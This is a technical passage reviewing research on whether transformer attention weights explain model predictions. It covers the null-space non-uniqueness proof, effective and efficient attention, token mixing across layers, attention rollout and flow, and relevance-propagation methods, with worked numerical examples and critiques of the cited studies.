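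In such a case, the match itself performs the computation that the description attributes to the network. The freedom of Jain and Wallace's search raised a similar suspicion. The result does not discredit interchange interventions in general, since a simple match leaves much less room for this error. But a high agreement score is persuasive only if the researcher limits the complexity of the match and shows that the same procedure fails on an untrained network. The researcher also needs to justify the limit, because a network may store information in a form that a linear match would miss.

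The technical dispute therefore comes back to the philosophical question of what counts as a good explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability researchers should work with philosophers on an ongoing basis to clarify the field's concepts and refine its methods. Grimsley and colleagues made a similar appeal five years earlier, and it holds up better than their claim that neural networks rule out surgical intervention.

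## Brunner and colleagues' proof that attention weights are not unique

Yang and colleagues supported their claim about transformers with both a philosophical and a mathematical result. Brunner and colleagues proved that when a text has more tokens than a head's value vectors have entries, different attention weights can produce exactly the same head output. Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights in recurrent models and found some that left the output almost unchanged. The proof does not depend on a search and applies to any head in a transformer.

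Brunner and colleagues infer that explanations based on attention "may be unwarranted". The mathematics is sound, but this inference needs a further argument.

### The proof

A head takes a weighted sum of value vectors, and the layer multiplies the result by its share of the matrix that joins the heads. Both steps are linear, so multiplying the value vectors by that matrix first gives the same result. For a text of *n* tokens, the head's contribution to the layer is

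$$AVH = A\,(E W^V H) = AT$$

Here *A* holds the attention weights, with one row for each position, and *E* holds the hidden states. *W<sup>V</sup>* is the head's value matrix and *H* is the head's part of the joining matrix. Each row of *T* is therefore one token's value vector, converted to the size of a hidden state. If *a* is one row of *A*, the head's output at that position is *aT*.

The rank of a matrix is the number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. The rank of a product cannot exceed the rank of any of its factors, so if value vectors have *d<sub>v</sub>* entries,

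$$\mathrm{rank}(T) \le \min(n, d_v)$$

When *n* is larger than *d<sub>v</sub>*, some rows of *T* must be linear combinations of others, so there are non-zero vectors *x* for which *xT* = 0. Adding one of them to the attention weights *a* leaves the output unchanged, since (*a* + *x*)*T* = *aT*. Together with the zero vector, these vectors form the left null space of *T*, which has at least *n* − *d<sub>v</sub>* dimensions.

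The new weights must also sum to one, so the entries of *x* must sum to zero. Brunner and colleagues include this condition by adding a column of ones to *T*. The extra equation removes at most one dimension:

$$\dim\{x : x\,[T, \mathbf{1}] = 0\} \ \ge\ n - d_v - 1$$

Finally, no weight may become negative. The softmax gives every token a weight above zero, so there is always room for a small enough step. In a given direction *x*, the largest multiple of *x* that can be added is

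$$\lambda_{\max} = \min_{i:\, x_i < 0} \frac{a_i}{-x_i}$$

The rest of the model receives only the head's output, so the final prediction doesn't change either.

### Three tokens with the same output

The smallest example has three tokens whose value vectors are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. With *n* = 3 and *d<sub>v</sub>* = 1, the formula gives one free dimension. Any change to the weights that keeps the output the same must be a multiple of (1, −2, 1), which moves attention from the middle token to the other two in equal amounts, or the reverse.

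| Attention weights | Weighted sum | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.9 | 2 |
| (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 + 0 + 1.5 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 + 2 + 0 | 2 |

A softmax can approximate the last two rows as closely as one likes, but it cannot match them exactly. One attention map would highlight only the middle token and another would leave it out, even though the head's output is the same.

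Brunner and colleagues note an exception for one-hot attention, where a single token gets all the weight. The weights (1, 0, 0) are the only permitted ones that give an output of 1. The weights (0, 1, 0) are also one-hot, but other weights give the same output because the middle value is the average of the other two. In general, one-hot weights are unique unless the chosen token's value vector is a weighted average of other tokens' value vectors.

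A softmax never reaches the exception, but it can come close enough for the exception to matter. The proof establishes how many directions the weights can move in, but not how far they can move. Suppose the weights are (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), which give an output of 1.03. Infinitely many other sets of weights give the same output, but in all of them the first token's weight lies between 0.97 and 0.985, so their attention maps would look the same.

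### How many free dimensions?

Heads in the smaller BERT model have value vectors with 64 entries. The table applies the formula to one position in one such head, assuming *T* has the highest possible rank.

| Tokens | Free dimensions if the weights need only sum to one | Removed by the output | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63 | 63 | 0 |
| 128 | 127 | 64 | 63 |
| 512 | 511 | 64 | 447 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 64 | 935 |

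At BERT's maximum of 512 tokens, the head's output therefore leaves at least 447 dimensions of the attention weights undetermined. A hypothetical head with a 128-entry output reading 100,000 tokens would leave at least 99,871 undetermined.

The trained matrices can add to this freedom if their rank is below the maximum. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) found that all head matrices in the smallest GPT-2 model have the full rank of 64. But some have a noticeably lower effective rank, a measure that counts weak directions less. In those heads, further changes to the attention weights may alter the output only slightly.

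In a decoder, the number of free dimensions depends on the position because of the mask. With 64-entry value vectors, the proof does not guarantee any free dimensions for the first 65 positions. The attention weights at these positions are unique unless the value vectors are linearly related.

The attention weights in the older models were even less constrained. The output of Jain and Wallace's two-label classifiers depends on a single weighted average, so the weights can vary in at least *n* − 2 dimensions without changing the output, or 177 for an average IMDb review.

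### What follows for explanation

Attention weights are non-unique only when inferred from the head's output, because the queries and keys determine them completely. Similarly, someone who knows only that two items cost £5 in total cannot tell whether the prices were £2 and £3 or £1 and £4, but someone with the receipt can.

The proof still matters for claims about what would have happened under different weights. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, argue that non-unique weights rule out any explanation of the form "if the attention had been different, the prediction would have been different". Some changes to the weights do have no effect, but on Woodward's account a cause needs only some intervention that changes the outcome.

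Moving attention from one token to another always changes the head's output, unless their value vectors are identical. Changes to the weights leave the output the same only if they cancel out, which in a BERT head typically means changing at least 66 weights at once, in exact proportions. The proof therefore doesn't show that the output would have been the same if the head had attended to "film" instead of "dull".

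The proof rules out treating an attention map as the only weighting that could have produced the output. Small differences between maps also mean less, since two different maps may have exactly the same effect.

### Do the queries and keys narrow the choice?

In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) object that the proof allows any non-negative weights that sum to one, whereas a head has to compute its weights from queries and keys. If each query and key has *d<sub>k</sub>* entries, the matrix of scores *QK<sup>T</sup>* has rank at most *d<sub>k</sub>*.

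The logarithms of the attention weights can show whether a head could have produced a proposed alternative, because they equal the scores up to an unknown constant in each row. If the scores have rank above *d<sub>k</sub>* for every choice of these constants, no queries and keys of that size could have produced the weights. An arbitrary set of weights may need scores of rank *n* − 1.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this on a single-layer classifier for IMDb reviews, with both *d<sub>k</sub>* and *d<sub>v</sub>* equal to 64. For each sampled review of 66 to 128 tokens, they used the method in the proof to generate 1,000 alternative sets of attention weights. Every alternative required a score matrix of higher rank than the head could produce.

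However, this experiment cannot rule out permissible alternatives. Score tables of limited rank are such a tiny fraction of all possible tables that random sampling would almost certainly miss them, even if there were infinitely many. Counting the adjustable numbers is more informative. The queries and keys contain 2*nd<sub>k</sub>* numbers, but *d<sub>k</sub>*² + *d<sub>k</sub>* of these degrees of freedom do not affect the attention weights. For example, adding the same vector to every key shifts all the scores in a row by the same amount, which leaves the softmax output unchanged.

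At 128 tokens this leaves 12,224 adjustable numbers, and keeping the head's output the same at every position imposes 8,192 conditions. About 4,000 free dimensions should therefore remain, roughly half as many as without the limit on the keys. This supports Bhardwaj and colleagues' more cautious claim that the weights are more identifiable than the original proof suggests but still not unique. With *d<sub>k</sub>* = 32, there would be only 7,136 adjustable numbers, fewer than the conditions, so the count no longer gives a reason to expect a continuous range of alternatives.

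Small keys need not prevent a head from producing varied patterns. Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller (2021), in *On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices*, prove that a head with fixed matrices can approximate any sparse attention pattern if its input changes suitably, and that the necessary key size grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. But changing the input usually changes the value vectors too, so the proof does not provide alternative attention weights for the same text. The guarantee also requires large keys. For 512 tokens that each attend to one other token, their formula gives a key size of more than 4,000 entries, even with generous error limits.

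### Designs with more identifiable weights

Bhardwaj and colleagues propose making the keys smaller. They also propose giving each head value vectors of 512 entries instead of 64 and adding the heads' outputs instead of joining them end to end. In theory, this second design makes the weights unique for texts of up to 512 tokens. In their trained IMDb model, *T* kept full rank up to about 380 tokens. They suggest that in longer texts, related words make it more likely that one value vector is a combination of others.

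Neither change reduced accuracy. The table shows five of their ten datasets.

| Dataset | Standard, key size 64 | Standard, key size 1 | Longer value vectors, key size 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.803 | 0.884 | 0.877 |
| SNLI | 0.659 | 0.675 | 0.663 |
| AG News | 0.870 | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| Yahoo Answers | 0.616 | 0.695 | 0.688 |
| Amazon | 0.887 | 0.924 | 0.907 |

These results are weak evidence about larger models. The classifiers had one layer and no pre-training, and on SNLI they were far less accurate than the DistilBERT model that Neely and colleagues tested, which had an accuracy of 0.871. A key size of 1 also severely restricts attention, because each score is then the product of two numbers and every position must rank the tokens in the same order or in exactly the reverse order. If a key size of 1 works best, the tasks probably depend very little on attention. For long texts,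 the second design would also require a lot of computation and memory, because the value vectors must have about as many entries as the text has tokens.

### Unique weights under other conditions

Whether attention weights are unique depends on which alternatives one allows. Brunner and colleagues keep the text and its value vectors fixed and vary the weights freely. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, in effect allow only alternatives that a model would compute for some actual prompt. They prove that, in a decoder, two different prompts almost never lead to the same final hidden state at the last token. Since the prompt determines all the attention weights, that hidden state in principle determines them too.

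Nikolaou and colleagues' proof compares the hidden states for two prompts as the model's parameters vary. The difference between the states is a type of smooth function that is zero either for all parameters or only on a negligible set of them. A single parameter setting where the states differ rules out the first possibility. Randomly chosen starting parameters then avoid the negligible set with probability one, and the proof shows that ordinary training does not lead into it. Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same state.

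The guarantee doesn't cover deliberate changes such as rounding the parameters to save memory. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that language models are invertible only when their inputs are restricted, not for arbitrary input vectors. Neither point conflicts with the null-space proof, because a different prompt generally produces different value vectors as well as different attention weights.

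This kind of uniqueness doesn't make attention a faithful explanation either. A tiny difference between two hidden states would be enough to tell the prompts apart, even if it had no practical effect on the prediction. The same weights can be unique by one definition but not the other, while the model's reliance on the highlighted words stays the same.

Observing many inputs can also reveal how a head assigns its weights. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) gives an algorithm for a single head with *d*-entry value vectors:

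1. Enter *d* basic vectors one at a time. A lone token gets all the attention, so each output is that token's value vector.
2. Enter the same vectors together with a zero vector. This makes *d* + 1 tokens, the longest text for which the null-space proof leaves no freedom.
3. Solve the resulting equations for the attention weights.
4. Take logarithms of the ratios between weights to recover the matrix that produces the scores.

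The method depends on choosing the inputs. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) proves that, when there are several heads, outputs across different inputs can distinguish those whose score matrices differ.

Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, extends the question to many layers of single-head attention, without a mask, feed-forward layers or residual connections. In this model, the outputs for all possible inputs almost always determine every layer's score matrix. Exceptions occur because a layer can make all its tokens identical, which hides what later layers would do with different ones. Even without an exact exception, recovery becomes harder with depth. A method that uses only derivatives at the zero input needs the 55th order to detect a change in the fourth layer's score matrix. These results concern trained matrices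 and don't make the attention weights for one text recoverable from one output.

### Effective attention

As a remedy for non-uniqueness, Brunner and colleagues propose splitting the attention weights into two components. One lies in the null space of *T* and contributes nothing to the output. The other is perpendicular to it, and they call this component effective attention:

$$A = A^{\parallel} + A^{\perp}, \qquad A^{\parallel}T = 0, \qquad A^{\perp}T = AT$$

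In the three-token example, the effective attention for the weights (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) is (1/7, 2/7, 3/7). It gives the same output, since 1/7 + 4/7 + 9/7 = 2, but it ranks the third token highest, whereas the original weights rank the second highest. Its entries add up to 6/7 instead of 1. Effective attention can also include negative numbers.

Brunner and colleagues compared raw and effective attention in BERT on Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. Below 64 tokens the two were identical, as follows from the proof. In longer passages, the correlation between them fell steadily with length. Part of this decline is expected whatever the model has learned, because the null space takes up a growing share of the available dimensions. The falling correlation therefore confirms the mathematics but doesn't measure how misleading the raw weights are.

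In the middle layers, average raw attention also has a high peak at the separator, a marker that BERT places at the end of each text segment. This peak disappeared in effective attention, as did a sharp peak at punctuation in the last layers. In one passage about children from military families, removing the null component made a different link stand out, between the verb "make", whose object is "them", and an earlier "them" 48 positions away that refers to the same people. Brunner and colleagues warn against generalising from this single case.

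### What effective attention leaves out

A short calculation shows a limitation of effective attention. Every matrix *T* has a pseudo-inverse *T*<sup>+</sup>, which serves as a substitute when no true inverse exists. Multiplying by *TT*<sup>+</sup> removes the null component and keeps the rest, so

$$A^{\perp} = A\,T\,T^{+} = (AT)\,T^{+}$$

The term in brackets is the head's output. Effective attention is therefore the output multiplied by the pseudo-inverse of *T*, and someone who knows the output and the value vectors can calculate it without seeing the attention weights. All three sets of weights in the example table have the same effective attention, including the two that highlight opposite tokens.

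This makes effective attention unique, but only because it discards whatever cannot be determined from the output. It is the set of coefficients with the smallest sum of squares among all those that reproduce the output from the value vectors. Brunner and colleagues describe it as the part of the attention weights that actually affects the output, but it is more accurately one convenient way to describe the output, and it need not resemble the weights the head used.

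For the nearly one-hot weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), effective attention is about (0.07, 0.15, 0.22), which ranks the first token last. Yet any permitted weights with the same output must give that token at least 0.97, so raw attention is almost completely determined. Value vectors with one entry are an extreme case, since effective attention is then always proportional to the values themselves. With 64 entries, it keeps more of the original pattern, though less as the text gets longer.

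A value of zero doesn't mean that a token was irrelevant either. In this invented example, each value vector has two entries.

| Token | Value vector | Attention weight | Effective attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Second | (0, 1) | 1/6 | −1/6 |
| Third | (−1, −1) | 1/3 | 0 |

The head's output is (1/6, −1/6). Setting the third token's weight to zero would change it to (1/2, 1/6), or to (3/4, 1/4) if the other weights were rescaled to sum to 1. The third token therefore has a large effect on the output, even though its effective attention is zero. So even if the separator's peak in BERT disappears, that does not prove that the separator contributes nothing. Measuring the separator's weighted value vector would be a more direct test.

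### Effective attention on classification tasks

Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, trained BERT on five language tasks and used an existing neural network to sort 1,000 attention grids per task by pattern. Vertical stripes usually mean that many positions attend to the same marker, and blocks mean that tokens attend within their own sentence. The table gives the percentage of grids with each pattern.

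| Task | Stripes, raw | Stripes, effective | Blocks, raw | Blocks, effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 27.9 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 32.6 |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 31.8 | 13.0 | 3.4 | 25.5 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 27.9 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 29.3 |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 17.6 | 14.6 | 38.5 | 33.8 |
| STS-B (how similar are two sentences?) | 35.5 | 13.6 | 4.0 | 36.0 |

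In the final layer, effective attention also gave less weight to the separator on every task except SST-2, and more to nouns, verbs and pronouns. The weight on the marker at the start of the text did not fall, as it had in Brunner and colleagues' single example. Sun and Marasović recommend effective attention for studying transformers, although it is slower to compute because each of BERT's 144 heads needs its own matrix decomposition.

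These figures may be unreliable because the network that sorted the patterns had learned from raw attention grids, so it may misclassify effective attention, which can include negative values. The sizes of some changes are also puzzling. Brunner and colleagues report that texts in the MRPC development set average 58 tokens, so most are probably too short for raw and effective attention to differ, yet stripes fell by more than half. One possible cause is padding, the blank tokens that bring every text up to a fixed length of 128. The model ignores these tokens, but their value vectors would enlarge the null space and change the calculation of effective attention. Sun and Marasović state the condition for a null space in terms of the maximum input length, which fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

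### A version that sums to one

Effective attention is hard to read as shares because its weights can be negative and may not sum to one. Naim and Asher therefore remove only the changes that preserve both the output and the sum of the weights, using the null space of *T* with the added column of ones. They call the result efficient attention. In the three-token example, the weights (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) become (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which still give an output of 2.

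Naim and Asher also claim that efficient attention is never negative and is therefore always a probability distribution. The nearly one-hot example (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) disproves this, because its efficient attention is about (0.82, 0.33, −0.15). These numbers sum to one and give the correct output of 1.03, but the last is negative. Their proof errs when it reduces the case of *n* + 1 tokens to that of *n*. It assumes that the remaining *n* weights still sum to one, which is generally false because the last token also has a weight.

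One could also require non-negative weights and choose the permitted set with the smallest sum of squares. In this example, that gives (0.97, 0.03, 0), which is close to what the head computed. Brunner and colleagues mention such alternatives but find it unclear how to interpret them, because the result would again contain components that do not affect the output.

Naim and Asher tested efficient attention on four datasets, using Wiegreffe and Pinter's models, which are not transformers. Replacing the original weights with efficient attention barely changed the predictions, as the mathematics requires. To try to show that different efficient attention leads to different predictions, they then replaced each weight *a* with 1 − *a* before the calculation. The predictions did change, but the new weights for a text of *n* words sum to *n* − 1. For an average IMDb review the total is 178 instead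 of 1, so the change may come from the size of the weights rather than from which words get the most weight.

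## How words mix across layers, and how attention is traced back to the input

Even if a head's output uniquely determined its attention weights, the weights after the first layer would still apply to hidden states that already mix several words. In an attention plot, a line from "film" to "dull" in layer 8 shows that a head combined the hidden states at those positions, not necessarily the two words themselves. Brunner and colleagues list twelve papers that interpret such lines as attention between words, including the papers that introduced the transformer and BERT. They ran two experiments on the smaller BERT model to test this interpretation, and the results seem at first to contradict each other.

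### Can the original word be recovered?

The first experiment tested whether a token can still be identified from the hidden state at its position. Brunner and colleagues used 408 texts, containing 21,723 tokens, from the paraphrase dataset MRPC. For each layer, they trained a linear map to turn a token's hidden state back into its input vector. They then searched the same text for the token whose input vector was closest in angle to the result. A token counted as identified if the search returned that token.

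The linear map identified 93% of tokens in the last layer, compared with 1.7% for random guessing. Without a trained map, comparing hidden states with input vectors worked well only up to about layer 4. A map trained on the first layer identified fewer than 70% of tokens in layers 11 and 12, so the way BERT stores a token's identity also changes with depth.

The 93% comes from an easier test than it may seem, because the search covers only the tokens in one text, 58 on average, rather than BERT's whole vocabulary. The input vectors also include the position vectors, so a hidden state could be matched to the right token by its position even if it had lost the word's identity. Brunner and colleagues cite evidence that BERT discards much of its position information after layer 3, so position probably doesn't explain the whole result, but the experiment doesn't separate position from word identity.

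### How much of a hidden state comes from its own word?

The second experiment measured how strongly each hidden state depends on each input token. Brunner and colleagues call their measure Hidden Token Attribution. If *x<sub>i</sub>* is the input vector of token *i* and *e<sub>j</sub><sup>l</sup>* is the hidden state at position *j* after layer *l*, the contribution of token *i* is

$$c_{i,j}^{\,l} = \frac{\left\lVert \partial e_j^{\,l} / \partial x_i \right\rVert_2}{\sum_k \left\lVert \partial e_j^{\,l} / \partial x_k \right\rVert_2}$$

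The double bars stand for the size of the derivative, so this is the usual gradient measure of sensitivity, applied to a hidden state instead of the model's output. Dividing by the sum over all tokens makes the contributions add up to one.

| After layer | Median contribution of a token to its own position | Tokens that are not the largest contributor to their own position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
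| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

After the last layer, a typical token still contributes about six times as much to its own position as the 1.7% it would contribute if all 58 tokens mixed equally. But almost 90% of the measured contribution comes from other tokens, mostly near neighbours, although distant tokens contribute more in later layers. Nouns, verbs and adjectives contribute more to their own positions than prepositions and articles do.

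One example text says that a company's pie business "doesn't fit" its growth strategy, then repeats the point in a second sentence. In the early layers, the hidden state at "fit" draws mainly on neighbouring words. In the late layers, it draws on the object "strategy" and on the "fit" in the other sentence. High attention to "fit" in a late layer could therefore reflect information from any of these words.

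### How a token can be recoverable and still contribute little

By the last layer, 30% of tokens are not the largest contributor to the hidden state at their own position, but the linear map fails to identify only 7% of tokens. So it correctly identifies at least 23% of tokens even though another token contributed more to the hidden state.

An invented example shows how this is possible. Suppose that each word is a single number and that a hidden state combines its own word *x* with a neighbour *y* as (0.1*x*, 0.9*y*). For *x* = 3 and *y* = 7, the hidden state is (0.3, 6.3). Multiplying the first entry by 10 recovers *x* exactly, because *y* does not affect that entry, even though *x* contributes only 10% by the gradient measure.

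The percentages are also limited by their reliance on gradients, which describe only tiny changes around the current input and so can miss an effect that has levelled off. For example, if a hidden state contains the smaller of *x* and 1, and *x* is 2, the gradient is zero, even though replacing *x* with 0 would change the state. Taking the size of the derivative also discards its direction, so two words that push a hidden state in opposite directions both count in full. And the measure treats all entries of the hidden state alike, whether or not later layers use them. The experiment is good evidence that BERT mixes words heavily, but the 10.7% figure measures sensitivity, not the share of a word's information that survives.

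### Different prompts, different hidden states

A stronger claim about recoverability is the 2025 proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that a decoder's last hidden state almost always identifies the whole prompt. They also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers prompts in practice. It relies on the fact that a decoder's hidden state depends only on the current and earlier tokens:

1. Try different tokens in the first position until one produces the observed hidden state there.
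2. Keep that token and do the same for the second position.
3. Continue to the end of the prompt.

On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from the hidden states of the smallest GPT-2 model, taking 28 seconds on average. However, it needs the hidden states at every position, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the final token's state alone to future work. Among 100,000 prompts, the two closest final-token states in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last.

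Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that the last hidden state "faithfully" encodes the input, and that this gives interpretability research a sound foundation. They are right that a researcher who fails to find some information about the prompt in that state cannot conclude that the information is missing. But "faithful" means something different when applied to explanations. Their proof also covers models with random starting weights, so the property cannot explain what a trained model does. And it makes every word recoverable, "a" as much as "dull", so it doesn't show which words affected the prediction.

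### Attention rollout

If hidden states mix words, one remedy is to trace the mixing back through the layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to do this using only the attention weights. The simpler one, attention rollout, has three steps:

1. In each layer, average the attention weights over the heads to get one matrix *W*.
2. Account for the residual connection by mixing *W* equally with the identity matrix *I*.
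3. Multiply the resulting matrices from the last layer down to the first.

$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad \text{rollout} = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

The next table applies this to "a dull film" in a two-layer model, using invented attention weights. Each set of three numbers gives the attention to "a", "dull" and "film".

| Layer and position | Attention weights | With the residual connection |
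|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, "a" | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 |
| Layer 1, "dull" | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.05, 0.85, 0.10 |
| Layer 1, "film" | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.40, 0.55 |
| Layer 2, "film" | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 |

In layer 2, "film" attends almost entirely to itself, and a map of that layer would give "dull" only 0.1. But the hidden state at "film" had already taken in a lot of "dull" in layer 1. Information from "dull" can reach the final state at "film" by way of any of the three positions, and rollout adds up these paths:

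$$0.05 \times 0.10 \;+\; 0.05 \times 0.85 \;+\; 0.90 \times 0.40 \;=\; 0.4075$$

The same calculation gives 0.0875 for "a" and 0.505 for "film", so the three values sum to one.

Rollout depends on strong simplifications. It gives the residual connection and the attention output equal influence in every layer, and it leaves out the feed-forward layers and the size of the value vectors. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) still uses the method, but cautions that the "influence" it measures applies only within the rollout calculation and does not track the model's actual hidden states. Rollout also produces the same map for every possible output, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out. For a film review, it would give the same map to explain either "positive" or "negative".

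In decoders, rollout gives more weight to the beginning of the text. The first token can attend only to itself, so once rollout traces attention back to that token, the attention stays there through all the earlier layers. If every position in a decoder with three tokens and 12 layers divides its attention equally among the tokens it can see, rollout still assigns 94% of the last position's attention to the first token. Abnar and Zuidema tested only encoders, and they recommend correcting for the number of visible positions before applying rollout to a decoder.

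### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema's other method, attention flow, treats the attention weights as the capacities of pipes. It computes the maximum flow between each input token and the final hidden state. The smallest weight on a path limits the flow through it, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the path.

In the example, the paths between "dull" and the final state at "film" can carry 0.05, 0.05 and 0.40, for a total of 0.50. The totals for "a" and "film" are 0.15 and 0.65. The three totals add up to more than one because the method considers each token separately, as if no other token were using the pipes. Attention flow also takes much longer to compute for long texts, because the amount of computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens.

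*Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky that attention flows are Shapley values and that raw attention weights cannot be. Shapley values come from game theory and divide a payoff among players according to what each adds, on average, to the groups they could join. They are the only division that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions. Here the payoff is the flow through the attention graph, so the proof shows that the method divides this flow fairly among the tokens. This helps explain a prediction only if the flow reflects how the model made it.

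### Testing rollout and flow

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a task where the relevant word is known. They trained a six-layer encoder to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". They measured each token's importance in two ways, first by replacing it with an "unknown word" marker and recording the change in the probability of the correct answer, and second by using gradients. They calculated rank correlations between these scores and the attention from the classification token used in BERT-style models. They also compared attention with gradients in a DistilBERT model trained on film reviews.

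| Source of the attention scores | Verb task, replacing tokens | Verb task, gradients | Film reviews, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, first layer | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout, last layer | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow, last layer | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

On the verb task, both methods were much better than raw attention from the last layer at predicting the effect of replacing a token. But in this model, raw attention from the first layer did almost as well as rollout. This fits the idea that mixing makes last-layer attention a poor predictor, because first-layer attention still applies to individual words.

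On film reviews, no method agreed with the gradients to any useful degree. The gradients may be a poor standard, so this doesn't prove that rollout and flow failed. Neely and colleagues found that established attribution methods barely agreed with one another on DistilBERT. The problem extends beyond DistilBERT. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation was below 0.5. Still, the film-review test included only 100 texts and provides no real evidence that either method works on a pre-trained transformer.

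### Passing relevance back from the output

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output instead. It takes the score for one possible answer and divides it among the numbers that produced it, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input. If *z<sub>ij</sub>* is the amount that unit *i* contributed to unit *j*, the basic rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\, R_j$$

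Suppose a model's score for "negative" is 10, with 6 from one hidden unit and 4 from another. If "dull" supplied 5 of the 6 and 1 of the 4, and "film" supplied the rest, then "dull" gets a relevance of 6 and "film" gets 4. The total remains 10 at every step. Because the calculation starts from a particular answer, "positive" and "negative" can have different maps, whereas rollout produces the same map for both.

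Transformers complicate this rule because the softmax is not a simple sum of contributions. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) approximates the softmax with a straight line near a reference point. It divides the constant part equally among the inputs and assigns the rest according to the gradient, so the result depends partly on the choice of reference point.

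In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) developed a method that passes relevance through both the attention layers and the residual connections while keeping the total constant. They report that it clearly outperformed existing methods on image classifiers and one text classification task. Those methods included maps based only on attention, according to the review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026).

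A later test outside language also favours relevance propagation over rollout. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) examined transformers that process the activity of genes in a cell instead of words. The study ranked inputs by each method's scores and altered them in that order. A higher result means a more faithful ranking. Rollout's three results were 0.017, −0.002 and 0.885, while those of AttnLRP, a form of relevance propagation designed for attention, were 1.283, 0.945 and 5.140. Altered inputs can make these results misleading, as in other deletion tests.

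Relevance propagation is no longer difficult to run on current models. The tool in *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) handled 31,464 of the 31,465 operations in a set of 15 models, including a small Llama. This shows that the method can be applied widely, but not that its relevance maps are faithful.

### Does weighted rollout trace anything?

Chefer and colleagues later proposed a widely used method that combines rollout with gradients, called Generic Attention-model Explainability (GAE). It multiplies each attention weight by its gradient with respect to the chosen output, discards negative gradients and averages over the heads. If *B<sub>l</sub>* is the result for layer *l*, the method adds the identity matrix to it for the residual connection and multiplies the layers together. For two layers this gives

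$$(I + B_2)(I + B_1) = I + B_1 + B_2 + B_2B_1$$

Only the last term follows information through more than one layer of attention. Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, argue that this term hardly matters in practice. In an image classifier tested on 5,000 pictures, the average entry of these matrices was about 0.00002, so their products were negligible. Cui and Fan then dropped the products and added up the layers. Removing parts of the pictures in order of importance gave nearly the same results with these simplified scores as with the full method.

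If this holds generally, the method traces very little. It adds up the attention from the classification marker to each position and credits it to whatever was originally there. Suppose "film" has absorbed information from "dull" in layer 1 and the marker then attends to "film" in layer 2. The method would credit that attention to "film" and give "dull" nothing for its indirect influence. Brunner and colleagues questioned the same assumption, that attention to a position can be credited to its original input.

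Cui and Fan also show that the balance can reverse. In a small invented model, the product terms were negligible at first but dominated after Cui and Fan multiplied the inputs by 10,000. So how far the method traces information depends on the scale of the model's output. Their preprint promotes a rival method, and the removal test covered only one image model, so the finding needs checking on text. But the algebra is simple, and users of the method can measure the product terms in their own models.

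### Learning how much each head counts

Cohen-Wang and colleagues' learned combination of attention weights, Attribution with Attention (AT2), makes no attempt to trace paths. AT2 gives each head *h* in layer *l* a coefficient *θ<sub>lh</sub>*, and scores a source *s<sub>i</sub>*, which may be a token or a sentence, as

$$\tau_i = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, a_{lh}(s_i)$$

Here *a<sub>lh</sub>*(*s<sub>i</sub>*) is the head's attention to the source, averaged over the tokens of the statement to be explained. Suppose one head gives two sentences attention of 0.6 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.7. A plain average ranks the second sentence slightly higher, at 0.40 against 0.35. With learned coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1 for the two heads, the first sentence scores 0.55 and the second 0.16.

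Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned a model's coefficients from 2,000 example texts, with 32 random deletions for each. Every deletion hid about half of the tokens from the model's attention. They adjusted the coefficients until the total score of the remaining tokens predicted, as closely as possible, how likely the model was to produce its original statement. This takes about 64,000 runs but is done only once per model. Scoring a new text then takes less than half the time of a single run.

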